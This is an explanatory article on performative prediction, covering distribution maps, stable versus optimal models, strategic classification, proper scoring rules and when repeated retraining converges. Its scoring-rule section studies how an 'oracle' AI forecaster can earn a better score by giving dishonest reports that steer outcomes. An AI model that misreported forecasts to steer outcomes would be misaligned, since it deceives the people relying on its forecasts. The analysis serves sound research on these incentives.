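# Performative Prediction and Performative Reinforcement Learning: Learners That Shape Their Own Data

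## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory about models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. The standard example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field when it first appeared in 2020. A bank estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default and charges riskier applicants more interest. The higher interest makes the loan harder to repay, so default becomes more likely. When the bank later trains a new model on its records, those records include defaults that the old model helped cause.

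Some forecasts are self-negating, unlike the bank's, which is self-fulfilling. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Sometimes the institution wants this effect. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes US school districts that predict which students may fail to graduate and then spend more on helping them. If the help works, many of those predictions turn out wrong.

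The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I promise" thereby makes a promise, and is not reporting on one.

### The distribution map

Ordinary supervised learning has no place for such loops. It starts from examples z = (x, y), where x holds the features (an applicant's income, say, or number of open credit lines) and y is the outcome to predict (default or repayment). A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, and θ stands for all of them together. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores how badly the model does on one example; the squared difference between prediction and outcome is a common choice. The examples come from a data distribution D, which fixes how probable each possible example is. The model's risk is its average loss over that distribution:

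Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Training is then risk minimization, a search for the θ with the lowest risk (in practice, the lowest average loss on a finite sample). D stays the same whichever θ the learner picks.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with a function, the distribution map, which gives for each model θ the distribution D(θ) that appears once θ is in use. For the bank, D(θ) describes who applies, what features they have when they apply, and how often they default at the interest rates that result from the model's scores. The model now affects its risk through both its predictions and the data, and this risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), is called the performative risk. A model θ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. It is performatively stable if no available model has lower risk than θ when the data distribution is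 held fixed at D(θ).

The definition leaves open how the shift comes about, but it makes the data depend only on θ, which is a strong assumption about memory, time and outside influences. In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the map stateless, meaning that it has no memory. Deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever the institution deployed in between. Suppose a bank's harsh model pushes some families into default in March, and the bank replaces the model in April and reinstates it in June. Under this map, the June applicants have the same distribution as the March ones, so the earlier defaults have no lasting effect on the data.

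The response is also immediate, in the sense that the next batch of data already comes from D(θ). Kehrenberg and colleagues put this more carefully, saying that the formalism assumes the data settle at D(θ) some time after deployment and stay there until the next deployment, without specifying the delay. A single step may therefore cover the hours traffic takes to settle after a change in the recommended routes, or the years loan applicants need to work out what a bank's model rewards.

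In the original theory, the data distribution depends only on the deployed model's exact parameters, θ. Two settings of θ that give identical predictions could therefore, in principle, produce different data. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most situations, since institutions usually keep their models private and people see only the predictions. Some later versions of the theory let the data depend only on the model's outputs, and others let each new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model.

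The learner does not normally know D(·). It sees samples from D(θ) only for the models it has deployed. Researchers also have difficulty recording a real distribution map, because they would have to deploy many models on a real population and wait for the response each time. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has done this. Experiments in this area use either wholly synthetic maps or a real, static dataset to which the experimenter adds an assumed response. They therefore test the theory's predictions about a given map far better than they test whether real populations have such a map.

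Practitioners already used the term "concept drift" for data that change over time, whatever the cause. A recession, for example, raises defaults whichever model the bank uses. The distribution map cannot express this, because the data would differ before and after the recession even under the same θ. Perdomo and colleagues accept that drift is more general, but argue that this generality has made it hard for researchers to agree on a common language and objective. They also find many performative problems in an earlier catalogue of drift problems. For example, fraudsters adapt to the fraud detector, and police patrol the places where a model predicts crime, which deters crime there.

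In a single bank's records the two causes can look identical, since defaults rise either way. Restoring the old model would help distinguish them. If defaults return to their old level, the result fits a distribution map, in which the data depend only on the model currently deployed. If they stay high, either something outside has changed or earlier models still affect the population. Most institutions instead retrain on fresh data, and under performativity, deploying the retrained model changes the data again.

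### Forecasts that must survive their own publication

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce valid economic forecasts. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of the argument, any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would change the outcome.

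The sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its popular name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency makes depositors withdraw their money, which ruins it. He contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. His definition is narrower than the modern one because the prophecy has to start out false, and he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. He worried that the prophet could cite the actual course of events as proof. His main example was racial prejudice in the United States, where white unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of unions and many other jobs, thousands of Black workers then took work from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton's evidence that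 exclusion caused the strikebreaking is that it virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had opened up to Black workers. The same test in machine learning is to deploy a different model and see whether the data change.

A forecaster can allow for the effect of a forecast and still publish one that comes true, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon showed it in the same year for election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Let ŷ be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows its publication. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Since outcomes also lie between 0 and 1, R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ = 0 and at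 most zero when ŷ = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once.

Suppose 6% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each percentage point of predicted default adds 0.4 points through higher interest, so R(ŷ) = 0.06 + 0.4ŷ. A forecast of 6% then produces a default rate of 8.4%, while a forecast of 10% produces exactly 10%. The bank's records will match the 10% forecast even though the forecast itself caused four of the ten points, which is the kind of case Merton worried about. Now suppose ŷ is the forecast share of drivers who will take a certain road, and R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.8ŷ. If the forecast is 20%, 74% of drivers take the road, but a forecast of 50% comes true. The argument fails if R is not continuous. For example, if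 every driver takes the road when the forecast is below one half and none does otherwise, no forecast comes true.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, himself stated the theorem cautiously, claiming that in most cases of self-defeating public forecasts, at least one correct forecast exists conceptually. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it, the forecaster must know R, including how far people believe the forecast, and may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

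Little of this reached statistics or machine learning until 2020. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues keeps the idea of a prediction that still holds after its release, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the setting is different. An economic forecaster publishes one number about the whole economy, while a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and the reactions add up. People's features can shift as well as their outcomes. The model also comes from a limited family, such as straight lines, that may not contain a perfect predictor. A model may therefore be the best available fit to the data it produces and still predict poorly.

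### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) had already studied one such loop in *Strategic Classification*, as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change the features, at a cost, to get a better result. Jury wants decisions that match the true labels even after Contestant has reacted. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. For general cost functions, Jury's best achievable score is NP-hard even to approximate, which all but rules out a fast general method. For a natural class of cost functions, the paper shows how Jury can come arbitrarily close to that score, even with incomplete information.

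This is a special case of performative prediction in which the distribution map follows from a model of individual behaviour. Each person starts with a pair (x, y) drawn from a base distribution. In response to the model θ, they change their features from x to the x′ that maximizes the benefit of having x′ minus the cost of the change. D(θ) is the distribution of the resulting pairs (x′, y).

Perdomo and colleagues built a simulator along these lines from 18,357 records in a public credit-scoring dataset. Applicants can alter three of the ten features: how much of their credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. Their benefit is −θ·x′, so they gain by lowering their predicted risk of default, and their cost is ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), which grows with the square of the change. Setting the derivative to zero gives −θ − (x′ − x)/ε = 0, hence

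x′ = x − εθ

for the features that can move. With ε = 0.2 and a weight of 0.5 on open credit lines, every applicant lowers that feature by 0.1. A larger ε makes change cheaper and moves the data further for the same model. The outcome y stays as it was, so in this simulator an applicant who closes a credit line looks safer to the bank and is exactly as likely to default as before.

This strategic behaviour occurs in practice. *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a conference tutorial by Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), cites 2011 work by the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover on government scores of people's economic status. Agencies used the scores to allocate benefits, people adapted, and the statistical regularities behind the scores broke down. The distribution map also covers people who respond to a model without trying to fool anyone, such as drivers who follow a navigation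 app.

### Policies, games and self-play

A learner that takes actions influences its data more directly. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. Its policy, written π, is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation.

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

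In reinforcement learning, a policy already shapes its own data, because a robot that never opens a door learns nothing about the room behind it. Perdomo and colleagues note that one can therefore treat reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction, with D(θ) as the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits. Conversely, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as a Markov decision process without memory, in which each action deploys a model. Performative reinforcement learning lets the rewards and transition probabilities themselves depend on the deployed policy, whereas an ordinary decision process keeps them fixed.

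In game theory, a best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. A 1928 example of Morgenstern's shows why an equilibrium can be hard to reach. Sherlock Holmes is on a train and Moriarty is pursuing him. Whichever station Holmes chooses, Moriarty should wait there, and then Holmes should get off somewhere else. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, but one exists if both men choose at random with the right probabilities. John Nash's proofs that such equilibria exist use fixed-point theorems, including Brouwer's, as did the forecasting results of 1954.

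Self-play trains a policy in a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. A chess program that learns this way faces a stronger opponent each time it improves, and the games they play become its next training data. A language model trained on text from earlier models is also in a loop, though one without applicants or drivers. Neither loop obviously meets the assumptions of the basic map, because old versions can stay in the pool of opponents and old text stays in circulation, so the data can depend on earlier models as well as the current one. These cases raise the question of which loops between a learner and its training signal the formalism describes, and how well.

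## Performative stability and performative optimality

Both solution concepts compare a model with the other available models, but on different data. Suppose a bank has deployed a model φ and collected records from D(φ). It can score any other model θ on those records without deploying it. Perdomo and colleagues call the resulting expected loss the decoupled risk, because one model produces the data and another makes the predictions:

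Risk(θ, D(φ)) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(φ).

When θ and φ are the same model, this is the performative risk, PR(θ) for short. In this notation, the two definitions become:

- θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every available model θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every available model θ′.

An optimal model therefore never has a higher performative risk than a stable one.

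Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*, picture the decoupled risk as a landscape. One axis is the model that makes the predictions, the other is the model that produced the data, and the height is the loss. Performative risk is the height along the diagonal, where the two models coincide. At a stable point away from the edges of the landscape, the slope in the prediction direction is zero. At an optimum, the slopes in the two directions add up to zero, because a step along the diagonal changes the predictions and the data together. A point can therefore be both stable and optimal only if the slope in the data direction is also zero, so that a slight shift in the data would leave the model's loss unchanged.

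### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Each toss has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, for some θ between 0 and 1, and the true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. The term μX does not depend on the forecast, while εθX is the forecast's effect on the probability. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

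If the data come from model φ, the expected loss of model θ is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = ¼ − 2θ(μ + εφ) + θ².

For a fixed φ this is lowest at θ = μ + εφ. If the coin did not respond to forecasts (ε = 0), the best model would be θ = μ, the ordinary supervised learning solution. A stable model is its own best response, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). To find the optimum, set φ = θ before minimizing. The performative risk is then

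PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and its minimum is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Each concept has exactly one solution here, and the two differ whenever ε is not zero. So a stable model need not be optimal, and an optimal model need not be stable.

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the three models compare as follows when X = 1. The losses are the same when X = −1, by symmetry. If the true probability of heads is p, the expected loss is p(1 − p) plus the square of the forecast's error. Even a perfect forecaster incurs the first term, because each toss is random.

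| Model | Forecast | True probability | Loss from randomness | Loss from forecast error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, θ = 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2016 | 0.0004 | 0.2020 |
| Stable, θ = 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.2006 | 0 | 0.2006 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.1994 | 0.0006 | 0.2000 |

The stable model's forecast equals the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 0.75 when the true probability is 0.725, but still has the lowest loss, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If ε were negative, so that the coin moved against the forecast, the optimal model would err towards one half.

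Replacing the optimal model with θ = 0.225 would raise the loss from 0.2000 to 0.2005, because the coin would become less lopsided. An analyst who looked only at the optimal model's records would still want to make the change, because on those records θ = 0.225 has a loss of 0.1994.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use an identity to separate two ways of lowering performative risk. Let φ be the model now in use and θ its possible replacement:

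PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term measures how well θ predicts under present conditions, and lowering it is learning in the usual sense. The bracket measures how much the loss changes because θ moves the data, and lowering the loss this way is steering. Until then, machine learning had studied only learning because it assumed a fixed distribution, which makes the bracket zero.

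Suppose the stable coin model is in use and the optimal one replaces it. On the old data, the new model has a higher risk, 0.2014 against 0.2006. The data then shift in response to the new model, which lowers its risk by 0.0014 to 0.2000. All of the gain comes from steering, which outweighs the loss in learning.

The amounts are tiny because ε is small and the coin is hard to predict. A platform whose recommendations shape what millions of people watch may be able to steer its users far more. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering with market power because a platform can push consumption towards patterns that suit its own objective.

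An institution can steer people even more strongly if it shows them one model and uses another. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study this case, in which the institution can choose any point of the landscape, not only those on the diagonal. If the coin responded to a published θ of 1 while the forecaster privately used θ = 0.3, the private forecast would match the coin's true probabilities (0.8 when X = 1) and the risk would fall to 0.16. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues treat this as a warning, because a bank controls what applicants learn about its model, and applicants can respond only to what they see.

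### When no model is stable

In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is again the squared error. The outcome is always 1 if θ is below ½ and always 0 otherwise, so the best response is 1 to any forecast below ½ and 0 to any other. Neither 1 nor 0 is a best response to itself, so no stable model exists, and retraining alternates between the two forever. There is still an optimum at θ = ½, because the performative risk is (1 − θ)² below ½ and θ² otherwise, which is lowest at ½, where it equals ¼. The outcome after this forecast is always 0, so the forecast is wrong every time.

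The jump at one half causes the trouble. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice because institutions often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. A bank that refuses every applicant with a predicted risk above 20% treats applicants at 19.9% and 20.1% differently, and a slight change in its model can move people across the threshold.

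Perdomo and colleagues rule such jumps out by bounding how far the data can move. They measure the distance between two distributions by the earth mover's distance W₁. If one pictures the distributions as two piles of earth, W₁ is the average distance one must carry the earth to turn the first pile into the second, when one carries it as efficiently as possible. The distribution map has sensitivity ε if

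W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models. If the map has some finite sensitivity, the loss is convex in θ and continuous, and the set of models is closed and bounded, then at least one stable model exists. The proof assigns to each θ the set of its best responses. Convexity of the loss makes each of these sets convex, continuity prevents them from jumping, and Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to set-valued functions, then guarantees a θ that belongs to its own set of best responses.

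### How far apart the two solutions can lie

Under slightly different assumptions, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model θ_S and every optimal model θ_O satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2Lε/m.

L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in z, which limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. A loss is m-strongly convex if it curves upwards in θ at least as much as the parabola (m/2)‖θ‖².

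The proof compares the optimal model's loss on the data that each model induces. Let d be the distance between the optimal and stable models. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss there is higher by at least (m/2)d². The optimal model's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on its own data. The optimal model's loss is therefore at least (m/2)d² higher on the stable model's data than on its own. But the two datasets are at most εd apart, so its loss can differ between them by at most Lεd. Hence (m/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and dividing by d gives the bound d ≤ 2Lε/m.

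For the coin, L = 2, m = 2 and ε = 0.1, so the bound is 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.028. The bound is loose but still useful, since θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues found something similar when they reran the credit-scoring simulator with only two features, so that they could plot the risk as a surface. For a small ε, retraining ended close to the optimum.

The bound is uninformative when it exceeds the width of the set of models, and L is often large enough for this to happen. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. In a one-dimensional version, the data consist of the single value z = 0.75θ, the loss is −θz + θ²/2, and θ lies between −10 and 10. The best response to data from θ is 0.75θ, so the only stable model is θ = 0. The performative risk is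 −0.25θ², which is highest there and lowest at ±10, where it equals −25. If a learner starts at the optimum θ = 10 and retrains repeatedly, θ falls to 7.5, then 5.6, while the risk rises from −25 to −14, then −8, and both approach 0. Here L = 10 and m = 1, so the bound is 15, although no model is more than 10 away from the stable one. With a wider range of models, the gap in risk between the stable and optimal models can be arbitrarily large.

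The outcome in this example depends on the feedback ratio ρ = εβ/m, where β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data. Retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1, but if ρ is between ½ and 1, it converges to the worst model. Miller and colleagues show that, more generally, the performative risk is convex if ρ is at most ½ and the distribution map meets a further condition (roughly, that a blend of two models produces data no worse than a blend of the two models' data). Any local minimum is then also a global minimum.

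### Two games

Each solution concept is also an equilibrium of a game between the learner and the population that produces the data. For performative stability, the two sides move at the same time. The learner chooses a model, taking the data as given, and the population responds to the model it expects. In a Nash equilibrium, the population's expectation is correct and the model is the best one for the data, which is the definition of stability. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), computing even approximately stable points is in general PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

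The second game is a Stackelberg game, in which the learner moves first. It can foresee the population's response, so it chooses the model with the lowest loss after that response, which is the performative optimum. Strategic classification is also a Stackelberg game, and Perdomo and colleagues point out that the institution's equilibrium classifiers there are exactly the performative optima. The learner can't do worse by moving first, because it could commit to the stable model and face the same data as in the first game.

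A real bank commits first, since applicants see its decisions before they adapt. But if it fits each new model to past records as though the data were fixed, it acts as a player in the simultaneous game and gives up the leader's advantage.

### Forecasters and scoring rules

The coin example suggested that an honest forecast doesn't always have the lowest loss. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine how general this is in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They are interested in proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would only answer questions and make forecasts, but the mathematics applies equally to a human expert.

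A forecaster reports a probability for each possible outcome and receives a score S that depends on the report and on what happens. S is strictly proper if, whenever the report has no influence on the outcome, the forecaster's expected score is highest only when the report matches the forecaster's beliefs. Two strictly proper scores are the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the quadratic score, which amounts to the negative squared error. Standard language-model training maximizes the logarithmic score.

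The outcome may also depend on the report, so that when the forecaster reports p, the outcome follows the distribution f(p). A report is self-consistent, and in this sense honest, if f(p) = p. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the self-consistent ones. This is because f(p) is the only best report when the outcome distribution is held fixed at f(p), so p is a best response to the distribution it produces exactly when p = f(p). Stability guarantees accuracy here because the forecaster can report any distribution, not just those in a limited family of models.

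Score-maximizing reports are another matter. Take a yes-or-no event, with p the reported probability and f(p) the true probability that results. The expected squared error is

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

Setting its derivative to zero gives a simple rule for any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The error equals the slope of f (the forecaster's influence) times the distance of the report from one half. In the coin example at X = 1, the slope is 0.1 and the report is 0.75, so the error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, as in the table. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or reports exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for every twice-differentiable strictly proper scoring rule. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no report strictly inside the range is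 both self-consistent and score-maximizing.

The report that minimizes expected squared error can be far from the true probability. Suppose a forecast of p makes the event's true probability f(p) = 0.255 + 0.5p, so each extra point of forecast probability adds half a point to the true one. The only self-consistent report is 51%, which has an expected squared error of 0.2499. A report of 100% has the lowest expected squared error, 0.245, even though the event then happens 75.5% of the time.

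Oesterheld and colleagues limit how bad this can get. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true distribution is p, let B be a limit on the slope of G and m a lower limit on its curvature, and let s limit the slope of f. A score-maximizing report then satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ sB/m,

and if s is below 1, its distance from the one self-consistent report is at most sB/((1 − s)m). Under the quadratic score the first bound works out, for a yes-or-no event, at an error in the probability of at most s/2. With s = 0.5 that allows 25 points, and the example above comes within half a point of it.

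Their simulations with five possible outcomes used 1,000 random linear functions f, of which 948 gave a result within the time limit. The best report was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution, far below the bound based only on the strength of the influence, and 0.15 away from the self-consistent report. These are toy settings, and the figures depend on how the experimenters drew f, but they show that the errors are not rare cases found only in contrived examples.

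For yes-or-no events, whatever the limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper scoring rule brings the error as close to zero as one likes. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. A forecaster might lose millions for a small misreport near two thirds and a few cents for the same misreport near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this accuracy has the same defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

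With three or more outcomes, no proper rule works. With three, for example, G is a surface over the triangle of possible distributions, and it has contour lines along which honest reports earn equal scores. A forecaster loses very little score by shifting the report along a contour. If that shift happens to move the true distribution towards better scores, the forecaster gains by misreporting. When the forecaster's influence is small, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

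Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, look for ways around the problem. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the cases, which otherwise occur. No single forecast probability can then be correct, because a high one leads to distancing and a low one does not. A conditional forecast can be correct if it predicts many cases without distancing and few with it, because it affects the outcome only through the government's choice and covers both choices. The forecaster may still have a reason to misreport, since the report affects which choice the government makes and so which half of the forecast is scored.

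Their other remedy is to score only the mismatch between the forecast and the distribution it brings about. For squared error, this means keeping (p − f(p))² and dropping f(p)(1 − f(p)), which rewards a forecaster for making the outcome predictable. If y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes under the same forecast, the expected value of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − f(p))². A bank with thousands of similar borrowers could calculate this product, but a forecaster of a single election could not, because there is only one outcome.

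### Which solution to want

Stability has the practical advantage that an institution can check it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the institution collects data under its current model, fits the best model to those data, and sees whether the current model does as well on them. Optimality is harder to certify, because the institution generally cannot tell from current data how any other model would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

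A stable point can be bad even for the learner. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues adapt an example in which a model sets a price and customers buy less as it rises. Suppose demand is 100 − 2θ units at price θ. A seller who takes demand as given wants a higher price as long as anyone is buying. At a price of 50, nobody buys. Given those data, no other price would earn more, so 50 is stable. The optimal price is 25, at which the seller earns 1,250.

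A stable forecast can also be accurate and bad for everyone else. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers consult before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run matches the forecast. All three forecasts are therefore stable, and stability is no reason to prefer 10%. The quadratic score doesn't favour 10% over 90% either, because both get the same expected score. It does rule out 60%, since a proper score favours the extremes among self-consistent reports.

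Optimality has a different weakness when the loss is prediction error. Suppose a school district forecasts each student's risk of failing to graduate and helps everyone whose forecast is at least 70%. One student's true risk is 90% without help and 50% with it. A forecast of 90%, the student's risk without help, triggers the help and has an expected squared error of 0.41. A forecast of 69% withholds the help and has an expected squared error of 0.13, the lowest of any whole percentage. The model with the lowest performative risk would therefore leave this student without help, because an outcome with a 90% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

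Miller and colleagues argue for optimizing performative risk directly, since stability is a poor guide to how well a model performs after deployment. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer stable forecasts, because people can rely on them and because the forecaster then does not choose among possible futures to improve its score. Much of the disagreement is about what the loss measures. The seller's loss is lost revenue, which the seller cares about, so it makes sense to anticipate how customers will respond. The school's loss is forecast error, but the school cares about graduation. If its loss counted dropouts instead, steering outcomes would mean getting help to the students who benefit from it.

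## When repeated retraining settles

A bank that keeps refitting its model to fresh records can settle only on a performatively stable model, because any other model would change at the next refit. To see whether the bank reaches one, let G(θ) be the model θ′ that minimizes Risk(θ′, D(θ)), the risk on the data from θ. Retraining deploys some first model θ₀, then θ₁ = G(θ₀), θ₂ = G(θ₁) and so on.

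For the biased coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ. A forecaster who starts with the supervised solution, 0.2, moves to 0.22, then 0.222, then 0.2222. Each refit removes nine tenths of the remaining distance to the stable model, which is 2/9.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way whenever three constants stand in the right proportion.

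- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move, in earth mover's distance, per unit change in the model.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient changes. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) collects the slopes of the loss in each parameter, and smoothness requires ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖ for any two examples, with the same bound for any two models.
- The strong convexity m is a minimum amount of curvature: ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (m/2)‖θ − θ′‖². The first two terms on the right describe the tangent at θ′, so the loss has to rise above its tangent at least as fast as a parabola.

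Under these conditions, for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/m.

To see why, let θ and θ′ be a distance d apart and their refits, G(θ) and G(θ′), a distance r apart. The proof compares the gradient of the risk at G(θ′) on the two datasets.

1. On the data from θ′, G(θ′) has the lowest risk, so the gradient there is zero.
2. On the data from θ, the lowest point is G(θ), which is r away. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least m per unit of distance from the lowest point, so at G(θ′) it is at least mr.
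3. Swapping one dataset for the other therefore changes the gradient at G(θ′) by at least mr. But the datasets are at most εd apart, and smoothness limits the resulting change to εβd.

Hence mr ≤ εβd, which is the theorem. (If a lowest point lies on the edge of the permitted set, the gradient there need not be zero, but a version of the argument with inequalities gives the same bound.) The data shift moves successive refits apart, curvature keeps them close, and ρ measures the first effect relative to the second.

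If ρ is below 1, G shrinks the distance between any two models. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, G then has exactly one fixed point, the stable model, and retraining converges to it from any start. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. Cutting that distance to 1% of its initial value takes at most 7 rounds when ρ = 0.5, 44 when ρ = 0.9, and 459 when ρ = 0.99.

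Changing the units of θ does not help, because the ratio stays the same. A scale that halves ε also halves the smoothness in the data and reduces m to a quarter of its value (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020, *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*).

### Where retraining fails

Perdomo and colleagues give examples of how retraining can fail when each of their assumptions is dropped. The most surprising example uses a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, which in ordinary supervised learning usually just makes training slower. Let models be numbers between −1 and 1, and let β and ε be positive. Deploying a model φ produces the outcome y = εφ, and the loss of a model θ is βyθ. On data from φ, the loss of θ is therefore βεφθ, a straight line in θ. If φ is positive, the line slopes upwards, so the best model is −1. On data from −1, the line slopes downwards,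 so the best model is 1. Retraining from any start except 0 therefore ends up alternating between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. The stable model is 0, where the line is flat and all models do equally well, but retraining never approaches it.

Retraining can also fail to settle when the loss has plenty of curvature, if the loss has a kink where its gradient jumps. In one such example with ε = 0.1, retraining alternates between the parameter values 2 and −5.

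In the remaining case, the data are too sensitive to the model. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, so that ρ = ε and G(θ) = 1 + εθ. When ε = 1, each refit adds 1 to θ, so no stable model exists. When ε = 2, θ = −1 is a stable model, but a learner that starts at 0 moves away from it, to 1, 3, 7 and 15.

These examples show that the threshold is tight in the worst case, but retraining may still converge on some problems with ρ above 1. An institution can lower ρ by adding a penalty on large parameters, which raises m, but the penalty also changes the model that retraining converges to.

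### Small steps and delayed deployment

Full refits are expensive, so many systems update with gradient steps instead:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where η is the step size. The gradient treats the current data as fixed, so the method seeks a stable model, just as refitting does.

Perdomo and colleagues proved convergence only under a stricter condition on ε. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that gradient descent converges with sufficiently small steps whenever ρ is below 1 and the stable model is not on the edge of the permitted set. Curvature moves the parameters toward the stable model at a rate of at least m per unit of distance from it, and the shift in the data can cancel at most εβ of that. The difference, m − εβ, plays the role that m plays in ordinary gradient descent.

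Full refits and gradient steps have the same worst-case threshold, but beyond it they can behave differently on a given problem. Suppose the outcome is y = 1 − 2θ, so raising the forecast θ lowers the outcome by twice as much, and the loss is ½(y − θ)². Here ρ = 2. Full refits starting from 0 give 1, −1, 3 and −5, moving further from the stable forecast of 1/3 each time. Gradient steps with η = 0.1 remove 30% of the remaining distance each time. For forecasts that tend to be self-defeating, such as traffic forecasts, small updates can therefore converge even when the forecast strongly influences the outcome.

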